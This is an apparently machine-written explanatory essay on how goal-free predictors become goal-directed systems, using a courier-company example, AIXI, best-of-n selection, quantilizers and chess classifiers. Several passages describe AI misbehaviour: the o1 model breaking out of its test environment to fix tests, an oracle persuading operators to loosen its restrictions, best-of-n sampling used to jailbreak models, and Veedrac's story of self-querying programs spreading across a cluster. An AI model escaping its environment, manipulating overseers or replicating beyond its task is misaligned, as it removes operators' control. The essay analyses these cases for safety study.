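# How goal-directed systems can arise from predictors that have no goals

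## Predictors, agents and the question of where a goal resides

A predictor takes a question and its context and returns a probability or a sampled answer. Weather models and credit-scoring models are predictors, and so is a language model after its first round of training, when it only predicts how a text continues. People judge a predictor by its accuracy, and it can be accurate without favouring any outcome over another. An agent acts to bring about particular outcomes. Several proposals for making advanced AI safe depend on building only predictors, but a predictor with no goals can be part of a system that has one.

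A courier company might run two programs. The first is a forecaster, which takes a van, an address, a route and the current traffic, and returns the probability that the parcel will arrive within the hour. It does nothing else. The second is a dispatch program a few lines long, which runs the forecaster on every available route and sends the van down the one with the highest probability. On an ordinary morning the forecaster gives the bridge 0.9 and the ring road 0.7, so the van takes the bridge. If an accident closes the bridge, its probability drops to 0.05 and the van takes the ring road. If the ring road closes too, the van goes through the old town, at 0.4. A bystander who knew nothing about the software would reasonably conclude that something in the company was trying to deliver parcels on time, but it is surprisingly hard to say which part.

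### The vocabulary

A selector is any rule, program or person that uses predictions to pick an action or an answer. The dispatch program is a selector, and so is a driver who reads the forecaster's figures off a screen and chooses a road. A scaffold is ordinary code that queries a model repeatedly, stores its outputs and passes some of them to tools, such as a web browser or a van's navigation unit. An oracle is an AI system that only answers questions. The forecaster is a very narrow oracle, but most writing about oracles concerns imaginary ones that can answer nearly anything.

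Developers often train a forecaster to minimize the Brier loss, (p − y)², where p is the probability it gave and y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Suppose the evidence supports a 70% chance that a parcel arrives on time. A report of 0.7 then has an expected loss of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49, which is 0.21, while a report of 0.9 or 0.5 has an expected loss of 0.25. Any departure from 0.7 raises the expected loss by the square of the departure. The Brier loss is therefore a proper scoring rule, meaning that a forecaster gets its best expected score by reporting its true belief. This is guaranteed only if the report does not affect the outcome. If the delivery company published its forecasts for each road, and enough drivers moved to the most promising road to jam it, honest reporting would no longer be sure to score best.

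The Brier loss scores each forecast on its own delivery. This kind of training is myopic because the learner gets credit for its present answer but not for that answer's effect on later questions. For example, a pessimistic forecast in the morning might lead the company to put on extra vans, which might make the afternoon's deliveries easier to predict, but the morning's forecast would get no credit for that.

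Goal-directedness is harder to define, because the everyday idea involves wanting, and nobody can observe whether a dispatch program wants anything. It is easier to define by behaviour. A goal-directed system reaches its outcome despite obstacles, and its outputs would be different if they had different effects. The essay *Feedback is central to agency* defines an agent as a device whose behaviour depends on the consequences of that behaviour, so that the device and its surroundings move toward some target configuration in many different environments. A car that watches the other traffic and re-plans fits this definition, but a car with every turn hard-coded for one known road does not. A thermostat also fits to a small degree, because it turns on the heating when an open window cools the room. Agency therefore comes in degrees. The word "agent" suits systems that stay goal-directed over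 a wide range of situations, and researchers have proposed formal measures of how far a given system does so.

The courier company passes too, because its commands change when their effects change. Suppose someone miswires the vans' navigation so that the command "bridge" sends them round the ring road and "ring road" sends them over the bridge. After a few days of new data on what each command does, the forecaster's figures for the two commands swap, and the dispatch program starts sending "ring road" when the bridge is clear.

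The forecaster on its own does not pass. If we rewrite the dispatch program to pick the lowest figure, every parcel goes by the slowest road. The forecaster still gives the bridge 0.9, because its figures depend on the roads and on what the vans would do there, not on how anyone uses the figures. The company now delivers late as persistently as it used to deliver on time. This suggests that the goal depends on the selector's choice between "highest" and "lowest". But without the forecaster, the selector could not tell a clear road from a closed one and would fail at the first obstacle. Only the pair is goal-directed, because the selector supplies the criterion and the forecaster supplies the ability to get round obstacles.

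*Feedback is central to agency* points out that engineers build self-driving cars along similar lines. Part of the software estimates where the other vehicles are, and another part searches for a plan by simulating what would happen under each candidate. Some goal-directed systems can't be divided this clearly. A tree regrows a lost limb, and shifts its roots when its water source moves, without any internal search that biologists know of. It also grows toward the light, but someone who looked through its parts for a stored goal would find none.

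### Training process, component and system

Arguments about whether an AI is "agentic" often go wrong because the word can apply to three different things. The first is the training process. Gradient descent, which adjusts a network's parameters step by step to lower its loss, pushes toward low loss from many starting points, much as evolution pushes toward reproductive success. The second is the trained component, which is the network that training produces. The third is the deployed system, which is the network together with whatever selectors, scaffolds, tools and users people have attached to it.

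Whether the training process, the component or the larger system is directed at a goal are three separate questions. A courier company's forecaster was strongly optimized for accuracy and has no goal, but it works inside a company that has one. In the reverse case, a chess engine on a laptop in a locked cupboard searches hard for winning moves, but the system wins no games because nobody plays those moves.

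*Aren't AIs just tools?*, an online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, cites a case in which OpenAI's o1 model broke out of its test environment to fix broken tests, and treats it as a sign that language models already take initiative. The episode does show a goal-directed system, because it met an obstacle and found a way round it. But the behaviour alone does not show whether the goal lay in o1's own parameters, in the instruction to complete the task, or in the loop that fed results back to the model.

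### From oracle AI to partial agency

In *Thinking inside the box*, Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012) considered whether people could control a superintelligent AI by letting it only answer questions, and judged that even this narrow approach presents considerable challenges. People act on the answers, and a skilled enough system could use them to persuade its operators to give it more freedom. This framing assumes that the AI already has goals and that the restriction is imposed from outside.

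Holden Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, thought the supposition unnecessary. He had already argued the point with Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, in Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011), *Phone conversation, 5/10/11*, a transcript followed by weeks of emails. Karnofsky sketched a program modelled on Google Maps that predicts the outcome of each action on a list, scores the outcomes by what the user asked for, and displays the best action. Tallinn replied that anyone could connect a trivial "master" program to such an oracle and get a powerful optimiser. His example was a program that repeatedly queries the oracle for the packets to send to the internet to minimise the oxygen in the atmosphere.

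When Tallinn asked whether adding a loop of this kind would be easy, Karnofsky answered "Probably though not definitely." He was unsure whether a program that can only send data could accomplish as much as a well-funded human. He called the tool itself enormously dangerous, because it would help its user get whatever the user wanted. So the two men agreed on a good deal. In Karnofsky's view, the danger of a predictor combined with a greedy user came from the user.

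Karnofsky (2012) made the argument publicly in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, as part of a critique of the research group where Eliezer Yudkowsky worked. A tool and an agent both begin by calculating the action that would maximise some quantity. The agent then executes that action, while the tool reports it along with its likely consequences and the alternatives. In most modern software, programmers can separate these steps and leave out execution, and Karnofsky saw no reason to expect deception from the resulting tool.

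Yudkowsky (2012), in *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’*, argued that reporting an answer is not necessarily harmless. Google Maps can draw its answer on a map, but a program that proposes a DNA sequence to cure cancer has to explain something that no human can verify, so it needs a criterion for choosing among possible explanations. If the criterion is how well things turn out for the user, a false explanation may score best. If the criterion is accuracy, the program's answer can still do harm. In an example Yudkowsky took from a commenter, a patient asks for the cheapest way to be rid of a disease, and the program replies that the patient will soon die, unavoidably. The patient despairs and commits suicide, which makes the forecast correct and eliminates the disease at no cost. Yudkowsky added that a planning oracle would need much the same internal components as an agent, including a model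 of the world and a method for finding good plans without checking them all.

Karnofsky and Yudkowsky were partly describing different programs. Karnofsky's prints a ranking and stops, while Yudkowsky's selects its words by their predicted effect on the reader. That makes Yudkowsky's program goal-directed by the behavioural test, even though it can only produce text. His objection is weak against a route planner but strong where useful answers are too complicated to check, as they often would be for the very general systems both had in mind.

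Gwern's essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* argues that even safe tools would not stay tools, because agents outcompete them. One advantage of agents is speed. If a human overseer accounts for half the delay in a trading firm's decisions, no improvement to the algorithm can make the firm more than twice as fast, and a rival that removes the human will win. Agents also have an advantage in learning, because a system that can choose which data to collect and how to use its computing time will usually learn more than one that can't. An agent can also do nothing but answer questions when that is best, so in principle it never does worse than a tool, though Gwern grants that it needs enough data to learn when not to act. Gwern also thought that tools are hard to separate from agents in practice, since drivers who follow Google Maps become "appendages" of it and change the traffic it reports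 on.

The economic pressure to turn tools into agents is real but uneven. Automatic programs took over almost all high-frequency trading, while spreadsheets have remained passive tools for decades and their users seem content with that. A short post called *Tools want to become agents* reaches a similar conclusion without appealing to market pressure. If someone asks a tool for the best plan to reach a goal, the plan should make good use of everything that person controls. The tool may be the most capable thing they control, in which case the best plan uses it as an agent.

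Eric Drexler's 2019 Comprehensive AI Services model implies, according to the summary in *Investigating the role of agency in AI x-risk*, that advanced AI need not be agentic or power-seeking by default, though there may be pressures in that direction. Later designs such as Scientist AI, which would explain and predict without acting, rest on the same hope. In *Can we evaluate the tool versus agent AGI prediction*, a forum thread that looked back on the 2012 dispute, one commenter called both sides fairly wrong because AI had become much more general than the tool camp expected but remained extremely non-agentic. The claim that AI is non-agentic no longer holds up well, as the commenter allowed might happen. *If Anyone Builds It* observes that AI companies now try to make their systems agentic because users want them that way.

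In *Partial Agency*, Abram Demski (2019) shifted the dispute from trained systems to the training process. He asked why a learner that gets better at fitting its beliefs to the world does not also learn to change the world to fit its beliefs, since either would lower its loss. His answer is that this kind of training does not pass credit back from later questions to earlier ones. Suppose a network could accept a slightly worse score on one question to make a later question very easy. The gradient from the later question strengthens the parts of the network that took advantage of the easy question. It does not specially favour the parts that made the question easy, and the worse score on the earlier question has already weakened those parts. Over many rounds they tend to lose influence. Reinforcement learning, which trains a system on rewards that may arrive long after the action, does pass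 credit back across time, so it lacks this protection against learning to change the world.

Demski called all this rough intuition and left open whether anyone could formalize it. He also acknowledged that manipulation could arise by chance if the same parts of the network both set up the easy question and benefited from it. He did not think the argument ruled out a network with its own goals, because an indifferent selection process can still select a network that is not indifferent. The post is the first in Demski's October 2019 sequence, in which he set out to break down the concept of agency.

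A predictor without goals can become part of a goal-directed system through four mechanisms, all of which could occur at the courier company. The first is selection, which the dispatch program already performs when it picks the route with the best forecast. The second is repeated querying. A scaffold could query the forecaster about one leg of a journey, store the answer and move to the next leg, building a plan for the whole day that no single answer contained. The third is influence on the outcome, as when drivers read the published forecasts and crowd onto the road that looked clear. The fourth is retraining. If the company refits its forecaster every month on deliveries that the old forecasts helped to route, a version whose errors make the traffic more predictable can score better than one without those errors.

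## Choosing actions by their predicted outcomes

The courier company's dispatch program follows a general rule for making an agent out of a predictor: score the predicted results of every available action and take the action with the best score. The predictor supplies P(o | a), the probability of outcome o if the system takes action a. A utility function U assigns each outcome a number, with higher numbers for the outcomes its author prefers. The selector then picks

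a* = argmax over a of Σ P(o | a) · U(o)

where the sum runs over all outcomes and "argmax" means the action that makes the sum largest.

Suppose the courier company's vans can take three routes. Route A delivers on time with probability 0.9 and uses 10 litres of fuel, route B has probability 0.6 and uses 4 litres, and route C has probability 0.3 and uses 2 litres. If U is 1 for a punctual delivery and 0 for a late one, the routes score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, so the selector picks A. If the company keeps the same predictor but changes U to minus the litres used, the selector picks C. If U is instead profit, and each punctual delivery earns €12 and each litre costs €1, the expected profits are €0.80, €3.20 and €1.60, so the selector picks B, still using the same predictor.

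Now roadworks close the main road on route A, and the estimate for that route falls to 0.2. The punctual version of the system switches to B, which has an estimate of 0.6. The fuel-saving version still chooses C, because the closure does not get in the way of saving fuel.

### AIXI, the idealised case

*Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (Hutter, 2003) takes this design to its theoretical limit with an agent called AIXI. Its predictor, which comes from Ray Solomonoff's theory of induction, gives every program that could be producing the observations a weight of 2 to the power of minus its length in bits. It then discards programs whose output disagrees with the observations so far. The probability of each possible next observation is proportional to the total weight of the remaining programs that predict it. A program 10 bits shorter than another gets 1,024 times its weight, so simple explanations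 count most until the observations contradict them. If the observations come from a computable process, the predictions converge to the true probabilities.

The other half of AIXI is a search called expectimax, which handles decisions that come in sequence. At step k the agent takes an action aₖ and receives an input xₖ, part of which is a numerical reward rₖ. With m as the last step, AIXI chooses

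aₖ = argmax over aₖ of Σ(xₖ) max(aₖ₊₁) Σ(xₖ₊₁) … max(aₘ) Σ(xₘ) (rₖ + … + rₘ) · ξ(xₖ…xₘ | history, aₖ…aₘ)

where ξ is the universal predictor. It is easiest to read from the right. For every possible history up to the last step, the search finds the final action with the highest expected reward. It then goes back one step, averages over the inputs that could arrive there, and finds the best action given that the best final action will follow. It repeats this until it reaches the present. The long horizon matters because, as Hutter points out, an agent that maximised only its next reward would play very bad chess when the reward comes at the end of the game.

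Nobody can run AIXI, because its predictor is uncomputable. Hutter constructed a version restricted to programs of at most l bits and t steps per cycle, but its computing time grows in proportion to t · 2ˡ. For l = 100, 2ˡ is about 10³⁰.

*From AGI to ASI* (2026) explains that AIXI is optimal only on average. No agent gets a higher expected reward averaged over all computable environments with Solomonoff's weights, but other agents can beat AIXI in particular environments. Hutter gives an example in which the agent's first action sends it permanently to "heaven", where every later reward is 1, or to "hell", where every later reward is 0. Action 0 leads to heaven in one environment and action 1 does in another, so no single policy can do well in both, however good its predictions become after the first action.

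Convergence of the predictor also doesn't guarantee good behaviour, because an agent only observes the results of actions it takes. If the forecaster's initial predictions for the old town are far too pessimistic, the dispatch program never sends a van there, and the forecaster never gets the data that would correct them, though its predictions for the routes the vans do take could be perfect. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) shows that AIXI has this problem too. It explores too little, so it keeps the bias of its starting weights indefinitely, and there are many possible sets of universal weights to start from.

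### How accurate the predictor has to be

Real predictors make errors, but a short argument limits the damage. Let V(a) be the true expected utility of action a, for a U that lies between 0 and 1, and let W(a) be the estimate. Suppose W(a) is within d of V(a) for every action. Call the best action b and the chosen action c. Then:

- V(c) ≥ W(c) − d, because the estimate for c is off by at most d.
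- W(c) ≥ W(b), because the selector chose c.
- W(b) ≥ V(b) − d, because the estimate for b is off by at most d.

If every forecast is within d of the true value V, the chosen action c and the best action b satisfy V(c) ≥ V(b) − 2d. The loss can be as large as 2d. For example, if two routes have true probabilities of success of 0.70 and 0.60 and the forecaster gives both 0.65, each error is 0.05, and a selector that breaks the tie in favor of the second route loses 0.10.

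The argument depends only on the range of U. If the predictor's probability for every set of outcomes is within d of the truth, its estimate of every U with that range is also within d. The same predictor can therefore serve a company that wants its parcels to arrive and a saboteur who wants them to be late, and we can't learn which of them will use it by certifying its accuracy.

The premise requires accurate predictions for every plan, so a low average error is not enough. Suppose the predictor correctly gives 999 of 1,000 possible plans a 50% chance of success, but gives the last one 95% when it is certain to fail. The average error is below 0.001, but the selector still picks the plan that fails. Choosing the highest estimate favours plans whose chances the predictor has overestimated.

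*Embedded Agency* (2019) treats this as one of several forms of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure tends to stop being useful once people optimise for it. The mildest form, in which the winning option's score is partly due to luck, appears even under weak selection. Another form, in which other agents deliberately game the measure, tends to appear only when the optimisation is powerful. Designers therefore have reason to consider the strength of selection as well as its target.

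### Selecting among samples

A dispatch program can list three routes, but nobody can list every possible proof or computer program. A common alternative is best-of-n sampling, which draws n answers from a language model, scores them, and keeps the best one. The model still only predicts text, while the scoring rule determines which answer is kept.

Suppose a model produces a correct proof of some theorem once in 1,000 attempts on average, and a proof checker can recognise correct proofs. The chance that at least one of 1,000 samples is correct is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. With 100 samples it is about 10%, and with 3,000 about 95%. Taking more samples doesn't improve the model, but someone who saw only the selected answers would think it had improved.

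Researchers use the Kullback–Leibler divergence to measure how far selection has moved a system from its base model. It is the logarithm of how many times more likely selection has made an output, averaged over the selected outputs. Many papers give its value for best-of-n as log n − (n − 1)/n, which is 5.91 for n = 1,000 with natural logarithms. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (2024) that this expression is only an upper bound.

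Their counterexample is a model that outputs 0 or 1 with equal probability and a scorer that prefers 1. Best-of-n then outputs 1 with probability 1 − 2⁻ⁿ. The divergence cannot exceed log 2, about 0.69, while the formula's value grows with n without limit. The formula is nearly exact when every output is so improbable that the n samples are unlikely to contain a repeat, as with long texts. If the model produces the only correct proof with probability 1/1000, and the checker gives every failure the same score, the divergence at n = 1,000 is 3.71, well below the formula's 5.91.

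Whatever the scorer, best-of-n can make an output at most n times as likely as it was before. This is because the selector can only choose an output that the model has drawn, and the chance of drawing an output of probability p at least once in n attempts is at most np. A large n can still make an unlikely output much more likely. Beirami and colleagues cite work that used best-of-n to jailbreak language models, which means getting them to answer requests that their developers trained them to refuse. The attackers kept sampling outputs until a scorer detected one they wanted.

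### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor based a design for safer agents, called quantilizers, on a limit of this kind. MIRI's announcement *New paper* (2015) summarises the proposal, which she presented at a workshop in 2016. A quantilizer starts from a base distribution over actions, such as the probability that a human would take each one. It ranks the actions by expected utility and picks at random from the top fraction q of the distribution.

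The guarantee holds because restricting the choice to a tenth of the distribution makes each remaining action at most 10 times as likely. The expected harm from a 0.1-quantilizer is therefore at most 10 times that from the base distribution. If a human dispatcher would choose a disastrous plan once in a million decisions, a 0.1-quantilizer would choose it at most once in 100,000, while a maximiser might choose it every time. *Embedded Agency* compares this to picking an apple at random from a large heap with one rotten apple, where we can trust the pick without inspecting any of the apples.

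At the courier company, suppose human dispatchers send vans by route A 10% of the time, B 30% and C 60%. A 0.2-quantilizer for punctuality chooses from the most punctual fifth of that distribution. Route A fills half of that fifth and route B fills the rest, so the quantilizer picks A and B equally often. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) gives the exact formula, including how to divide probability between actions that tie at the cut-off. A 0.2-quantilizer for fuel economy would always pick C. Quantilizing therefore weakens the pursuit of the goal, but whoever sets U still decides the goal.

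MIRI acknowledged that quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. The guarantee could weaken with each decision. If a 0.1-quantilizer makes five decisions in a row, it can make a particular sequence of five actions up to 10⁵ times as likely as the humans would. The guarantee also depends on the quality of the base distribution, and *Embedded Agency* raises the question of where trusted distributions would come from. Human behaviour is the obvious candidate, but people sometimes do terrible things, and a quantilizer can make those more likely too.

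Weaker optimisation of this type also reduces performance. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) suggests that the added safety is unlikely to justify this loss, because the method restricts an agent's planning everywhere, including where strong optimisation would be harmless. This seems right for ordinary tasks, but it is less clear for rare decisions with very high stakes, where someone might gladly give up performance to limit how bad the worst case could be.

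### Conditioning on success

A system can also choose actions without a search, by predicting what someone who succeeded would have done. Chen, Lu and colleagues introduced an early example, the Decision Transformer, in 2021. They trained a sequence model on records of states, actions and rewards, then gave it a high target reward and had it predict the actions that would go with that reward.

By Bayes' rule, the probability of an action given success is P(success | a) · P(a) / P(success). The human dispatchers deliver on time 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.3 = 45% of the time. Of their on-time deliveries, 20% went by A, 40% by B and 40% by C. A program that samples its routes from those frequencies delivers on time 54% of the time, compared with 90% if it always chose A.

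| Rule for choosing a route | A | B | C | On time | Largest increase in any route's probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitate the dispatchers | 10% | 30% | 60% | 45% | none |
| Condition on a punctual delivery | 20% | 40% | 40% | 54% | 2 times |
| Best of 5 samples | 41% | 51% | 8% | 70% | 4.1 times |
| 0.2-quantilizer | 50% | 50% | 0% | 75% | 5 times |
| Maximise | 100% | 0% | 0% | 90% | 10 times |

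Best-of-5 and the 0.2-quantilizer can each make an action at most 5 times as likely as it is under the original predictor, but the quantilizer achieves more punctuality within that limit. This fits Taylor's result that quantilizing is optimal among strategies that limit harm in this way.

Conditioning on a rarer success shifts the prediction further towards the actions most likely to achieve it. Suppose the program queries the predictor for the route a van took, given that the van used the same route for ten days and was on time every day. The predictor gives route A a probability of 95%, even though the dispatchers seldom use it. A demanding enough condition can turn a system that mostly imitates the dispatchers into one that nearly maximises the chance of success, without any change to the predictor.

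A predictor can also produce goal-directed behaviour by continuing text written by someone who has a goal. Suppose a language model reads a skilled dispatcher's log, and the latest entry reports that the bridge has closed. The most likely next entry is an order to send the van another way. Nobody has specified a utility function U, and no program compares the routes. The goal belongs to the simulated dispatcher, so the model would produce a different command if the prompt presented the log as a saboteur's.

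A predictor can solve many chess puzzles by imitating other players. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) trained a small network only to predict which move the chess engine Stockfish would choose. The network solved 65.7% of a set of puzzles by playing the move it rated most probable. They also tested GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct, an older OpenAI language model, by giving it the written record of each game and taking its continuation as the next move. It solved 66.5% of a larger set. OpenAI had trained it on general text and then to follow instructions, so its chess ability presumably came from learning to predict the recorded games of many players. The Maia project, which Ruoss and colleagues also describe, predicts the moves of human players at different levels, which for weak players includes predicting their mistakes.

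### Observing an action and taking it

Imitation can fail when the person in the records knew something that the predictor can't see. Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021), in *Shaking the foundations*, illustrated this with two boxes, one holding a prize and the other a frog. The prize is equally likely to be in either box. An expert knows which box holds the prize and always opens that one. A model learns from records that show which box the expert opened and what was inside, but not how the expert knew.

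The model works perfectly as a predictor. Before the expert moves, it gives each box probability 1/2. Once the expert opens box 1, it gives probability 1 to the prize being there, which is correct because the expert's choice reveals where the prize is. If the model chooses instead and samples box 1 at random, it treats this choice like one of the expert's and again gives probability 1 to the prize being there. The true probability is 1/2, because a random choice reveals nothing about where the prize is.

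P(prize | a) is the probability of the prize after observing action a, and P(prize | do(a)) is its probability after someone intervenes to make a happen. Observing the action changes the probabilities of its possible causes. Intervening cuts the link to those causes, so only the probabilities of the action's effects should change. In the example, P(prize | a) is 1 and P(prize | do(a)) is 1/2. Ortega and colleagues illustrate the mistake of treating an action as an observation with an imagined fast-food chatbot that uses its own output as evidence about the menu. It answers that cheeseburgers are on the menu, accepts a correction to tacos, and returns to cheeseburgers when asked again.

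This can lead to bad choices as well as false confidence. Suppose there is a third box that holds a prize 80% of the time, whoever opens it. A maximiser that uses the observed frequencies gives boxes 1 and 2 each a 1.0 probability of winning and the third box 0.8, so it opens box 1 and wins half the time. The predictor's figures are correct for the expert, but for boxes 1 and 2 they overstate the system's own chance of winning by 0.5. With an error that large, the 2d limit allows a loss of 1, so it guarantees nothing.

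Conditioning on success has the same weakness. Ortega and colleagues point out that choosing a desired goal is itself an action, so treating the goal as an observation can give the model false information about hidden facts. A program that chooses routes by predicting which ones punctual deliveries took may copy a dispatcher who used the bridge only when a friend at the police station said it was clear. The program doesn't have the friend's information, so the bridge could be its worst choice.

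The problem shrinks when the predictor's input includes everything the expert saw. If the input shows which box holds the prize before the model chooses, observing an action and intervening to set it lead to the same prediction. Ortega and colleagues note that observations in some domains are rich enough to come close to this. Otherwise the designer needs to know which variables cause which, or to collect data in which the actions don't depend on hidden knowledge, as the courier company could do by assigning some routes at random. AIXI avoids the mistake because its predictor takes the agent's actions as given and makes no inference about why the agent chose them.

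### The chess classifier

The forum post *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* presents a paper in which Yoshua Bengio and a team called Safe Artificial Intelligence For Humanity propose Scientist AI, a non-agentic system. A commenter liked the direction but thought the paper drew too sharp a line between agents and non-agents. The commenter argued that they could easily train an AI that only classifies chess moves by quality, and that labeling its outputs "moves" instead of "classifications" would make it an agent without any change to the model.

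Ruoss and colleagues built a chess player that chooses moves by their predicted outcomes. They took positions from 10 million games on the website Lichess and used Stockfish to estimate the chance of winning after each legal move. They then trained a network with 270 million parameters to predict which of 128 equal bins each estimate fell into. The network trained on shuffled individual positions, so it never played a game during training. They then added a rule that runs the network on every legal move and plays the one with the highest expected value. The player reached a rating of 2895 in fast games against humans on Lichess, which is grandmaster level, but only 2299 against other programs.

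They also trained networks to rate positions instead of moves. After a player's move, such a network rates the position from the opponent's point of view, so the rule has to pick the move that leads to the lowest rating. Picking the highest would reverse the goal, as it did for the dispatch program.

When the move classifier was winning easily, it often put several moves in the top bin, and it could switch between ways of winning without completing any of them. In one game it chose a mate in five over a forced mate in three. It sometimes drew or even lost from overwhelming positions. Ruoss and colleagues worked around this by letting Stockfish choose the move when the classifier rated all of its top five moves above 99%.

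The 2d limit helps explain the weakness because it covers only a single decision. If each move can lose up to 2d, the losses over a game of n moves can add up to 2dn. One bin is about 0.8 percentage points wide, so errors of that size allow a loss of about 1.6 points per move and about 94 points over 60 moves. Stockfish's estimates also assume competent play afterwards, and a player with no memory of its plan may not play that well. A forecaster that predicts single steps very well can still make an unreliable agent over a long task unless something keeps track of the plan.

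Other commenters replied that training matters more than labels. One argued that dangerous agents are most likely to come from training that rewards outcomes, especially over long periods and with tight feedback from the world. Training an oracle instead favors true outputs, and whether an output is true doesn't depend on how people respond to it, except when a prediction influences what it predicts.

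Two chess networks illustrate the difference. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) examines BT4, which learned by playing against itself and also reaches grandmaster level without search. It would be hard to tell from a network's moves alone which kind of training it had. Suppose someone miswired each network's commands, as with the vans' navigation. With further self-play, BT4 would learn to send different commands, because it learns from the results of its games, whereas further training on Stockfish's labels would not change the classifier's ratings.

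Another commenter raised a harder case, in which someone asks an oracle what code to put in a robot and then installs the answer. If the question is "Which code would make the robot most likely to succeed?", a truthful oracle gives the same answer as a maximiser, because the question itself asks for the option with the highest chance of success. Bengio's team accept that a user could turn their non-agentic system into an agent by asking it what to do and repeatedly feeding back the results. They would rely on technical guardrails, security and law to prevent this.

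## Repeated queries, memory and agent scaffolds

The courier company's forecaster is stateless, meaning it keeps nothing from one query to the next. If the dispatch program sends it the same van, address, route and traffic twice, it returns the same probability twice. The company can still give it a history, without altering the forecaster, by adding a scaffold that stores its answers and what happened on the road in a file, then includes the relevant parts in the next query.

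Suppose a van has eight parcels to deliver. The scaffold queries the forecaster about the first leg, sends the van down the most promising street, and records how long the trip took. At 9:10 the driver reports that a crane is blocking a street in the old town. The scaffold adds the crane to the file and includes it in every later query about the old town. By noon the van's route depends on the whole morning's events, although nobody has changed the forecaster.

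Two lines describe the loop. Write mₜ for the contents of the memory at step t, yₜ for the predictor's answer, and oₜ for the observation that comes back once the scaffold has acted on the answer. Then

yₜ ~ P(y | mₜ)

mₜ₊₁ = F(mₜ, yₜ, oₜ)

In the first line, the predictor draws its answer from a distribution that depends on the current memory. In the second, F is the scaffold's rule for updating the memory. The rule might append the answer to a transcript, or replace an old plan when a new one scores better. P has no index t because the predictor is the same at every step, so any difference between its first answer and its hundredth comes from the memory or from chance.

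A language model already runs in a small loop of this kind when it writes, because it produces text one fragment at a time, using everything written so far as input for the next. A scaffold adds observations to the loop, such as the result of running a program or the contents of a web page.

Observations let the loop recover from failures. If a job has 20 steps and the model gets each one right 90% of the time, it completes all 20 without a mistake only 12% of the time. If the scaffold can detect a failed step and allow up to three attempts at it, each step succeeds 99.9% of the time and the whole job 98% of the time. This assumes that failures are independent and that the check is reliable. Someone watching would call the system with retries persistent, and that persistence comes entirely from the retry rule.

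### A search for a hidden string

A toy example helps show where the goal is. The memory holds a string of 20 bits, and a proposer flips one bit at random. A comparer holds a hidden target string. It keeps the flip if the new string matches the target in more places, and otherwise undoes it.

A random string has 10 wrong bits on average. When w bits are wrong, the proposer picks one of them with probability w/20, so the next improvement takes 20/w steps on average. Starting from 10 wrong bits, the first improvement takes an average of 2 steps and the last takes 20, for a total of 20 × (1/10 + 1/9 + … + 1), or about 59 steps. Drawing complete strings at random would take 2²⁰ draws on average, or about a million.

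The loop is goal-directed by the behavioural test. If someone corrupts five bits after the string reaches the target, the loop repairs them in about 46 steps. It also moves the string toward a new target if someone changes the original one.

The proposer flips bits at random and contains no information about the target, so it would work equally well for any other target. The comparer contains the target, and if its rule is reversed to keep the changes that match worse, the string ends up wrong in all 20 places. The criterion is therefore in the comparer, as it was in the dispatch program's choice of "highest" or "lowest". But the comparer can't reach the target without the memory. If the memory resets to the original string after every step, the string never has fewer than nine wrong bits.

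We could also replace the random flips with a predictor that has learned where errors tend to be and half the time picks a bit that needs flipping. The search then takes 20 steps instead of 59 and still ends at the comparer's target. If the comparer's copy of the target has one bit wrong, the loop always ends with that bit wrong, and the better predictor only makes it end sooner.

### Veedrac's self-querying program

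A programmer wrote the bit-string loop, but Veedrac (2022), in *Optimality is the tiger, and agents are its teeth*, imagined a predictor that writes the loop itself. The essay is a story about a language model with better intuition than any human, whose owner feels safe because of what it lacks. It has no wants, and it can't plan beyond a single pass through the network, which Veedrac equates with about ten seconds of human thought. It gains no knowledge from one query to the next. It has no conception of itself as a particular machine, and it doesn't know the details of the people and factories a real plan would involve. Its abilities come from many specialised tricks and a lot of memorised text.

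The owner asks for the best way to get lots of paperclips by tomorrow, and the model returns the names of two online shops. When the owner asks for a better way, the model returns a short shell script that queries the model for a list of ideas, queries it again for code to carry out each idea, and runs whatever code comes back.

Veedrac explains this answer without attributing a hidden motive to the model. The prompt describes a conversation with a smart and helpful language model, so the model writes what such an assistant would write. That assistant would know that language models can turn simple ideas into working programs, and trying many ideas is plausibly better than naming two shops. The model makes up the command for querying itself because it has no information about how anyone runs it.

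In the story the owner doesn't run the script, and Veedrac then considers what could have happened if it had run. The script might have crashed or placed a dozen unwanted orders. In a third version, one instance of the model infers from its prompt that it is part of an agent whose parts are badly coordinated. It suggests measuring the remaining time and passing that on to later queries. To do so, a subprogram has to rebuild the program that launched it, and the rebuilt programs then improve themselves in the same way. They spread across the computing cluster, many duplicating each other's work. Eventually one branch saves its results in a database, becomes better organised than the others, and shuts them down.

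The first step is believable, since coding models now routinely write programs that call other models. But the script is barely goal-directed. It runs some code for each idea and never checks whether any paperclips have arrived, so the model receives no observations, no memory changes, and the script doesn't respond if a shop has sold out. The printed script also misspells the variable that should hold each idea, so every request for code would omit the idea.

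The steps that would make the system persistent all come in the third version, and Veedrac introduces them with "maybe" and "perhaps". They require the model to infer its own role correctly, to write sound code through many generations of programs, and to run on a machine where its programs can start and stop each other. No experiment in the essay supports these steps, so its account of how a loop might acquire a memory and an evaluator that nobody gave it remains conjecture.

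Veedrac concludes more broadly that the danger comes from how good the answers are, and that an agent is only a convenient way to act on them. If the owner forbids the model to call itself, the next-best answer is to use some other model. If the owner wants only advice on building a paperclip factory, the best advice might be to use a self-replicating technology that anyone could misuse.

### Objections from the comments

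Some comments on *Optimality is the tiger, and agents are its teeth* disputed the model's supposed limits. One commenter pointed out that a text predictor imitates people who have wants and make plans, and that it can write notes into its context and read them later, so its time span is much longer than a single pass. Veedrac replied that being able to do this isn't enough, because ordinary text almost never repeats a note just to keep it in view, so training would penalise the habit, but granted that this argument might fail at some point. Later models do write themselves long notes, mostly because developers train them to.

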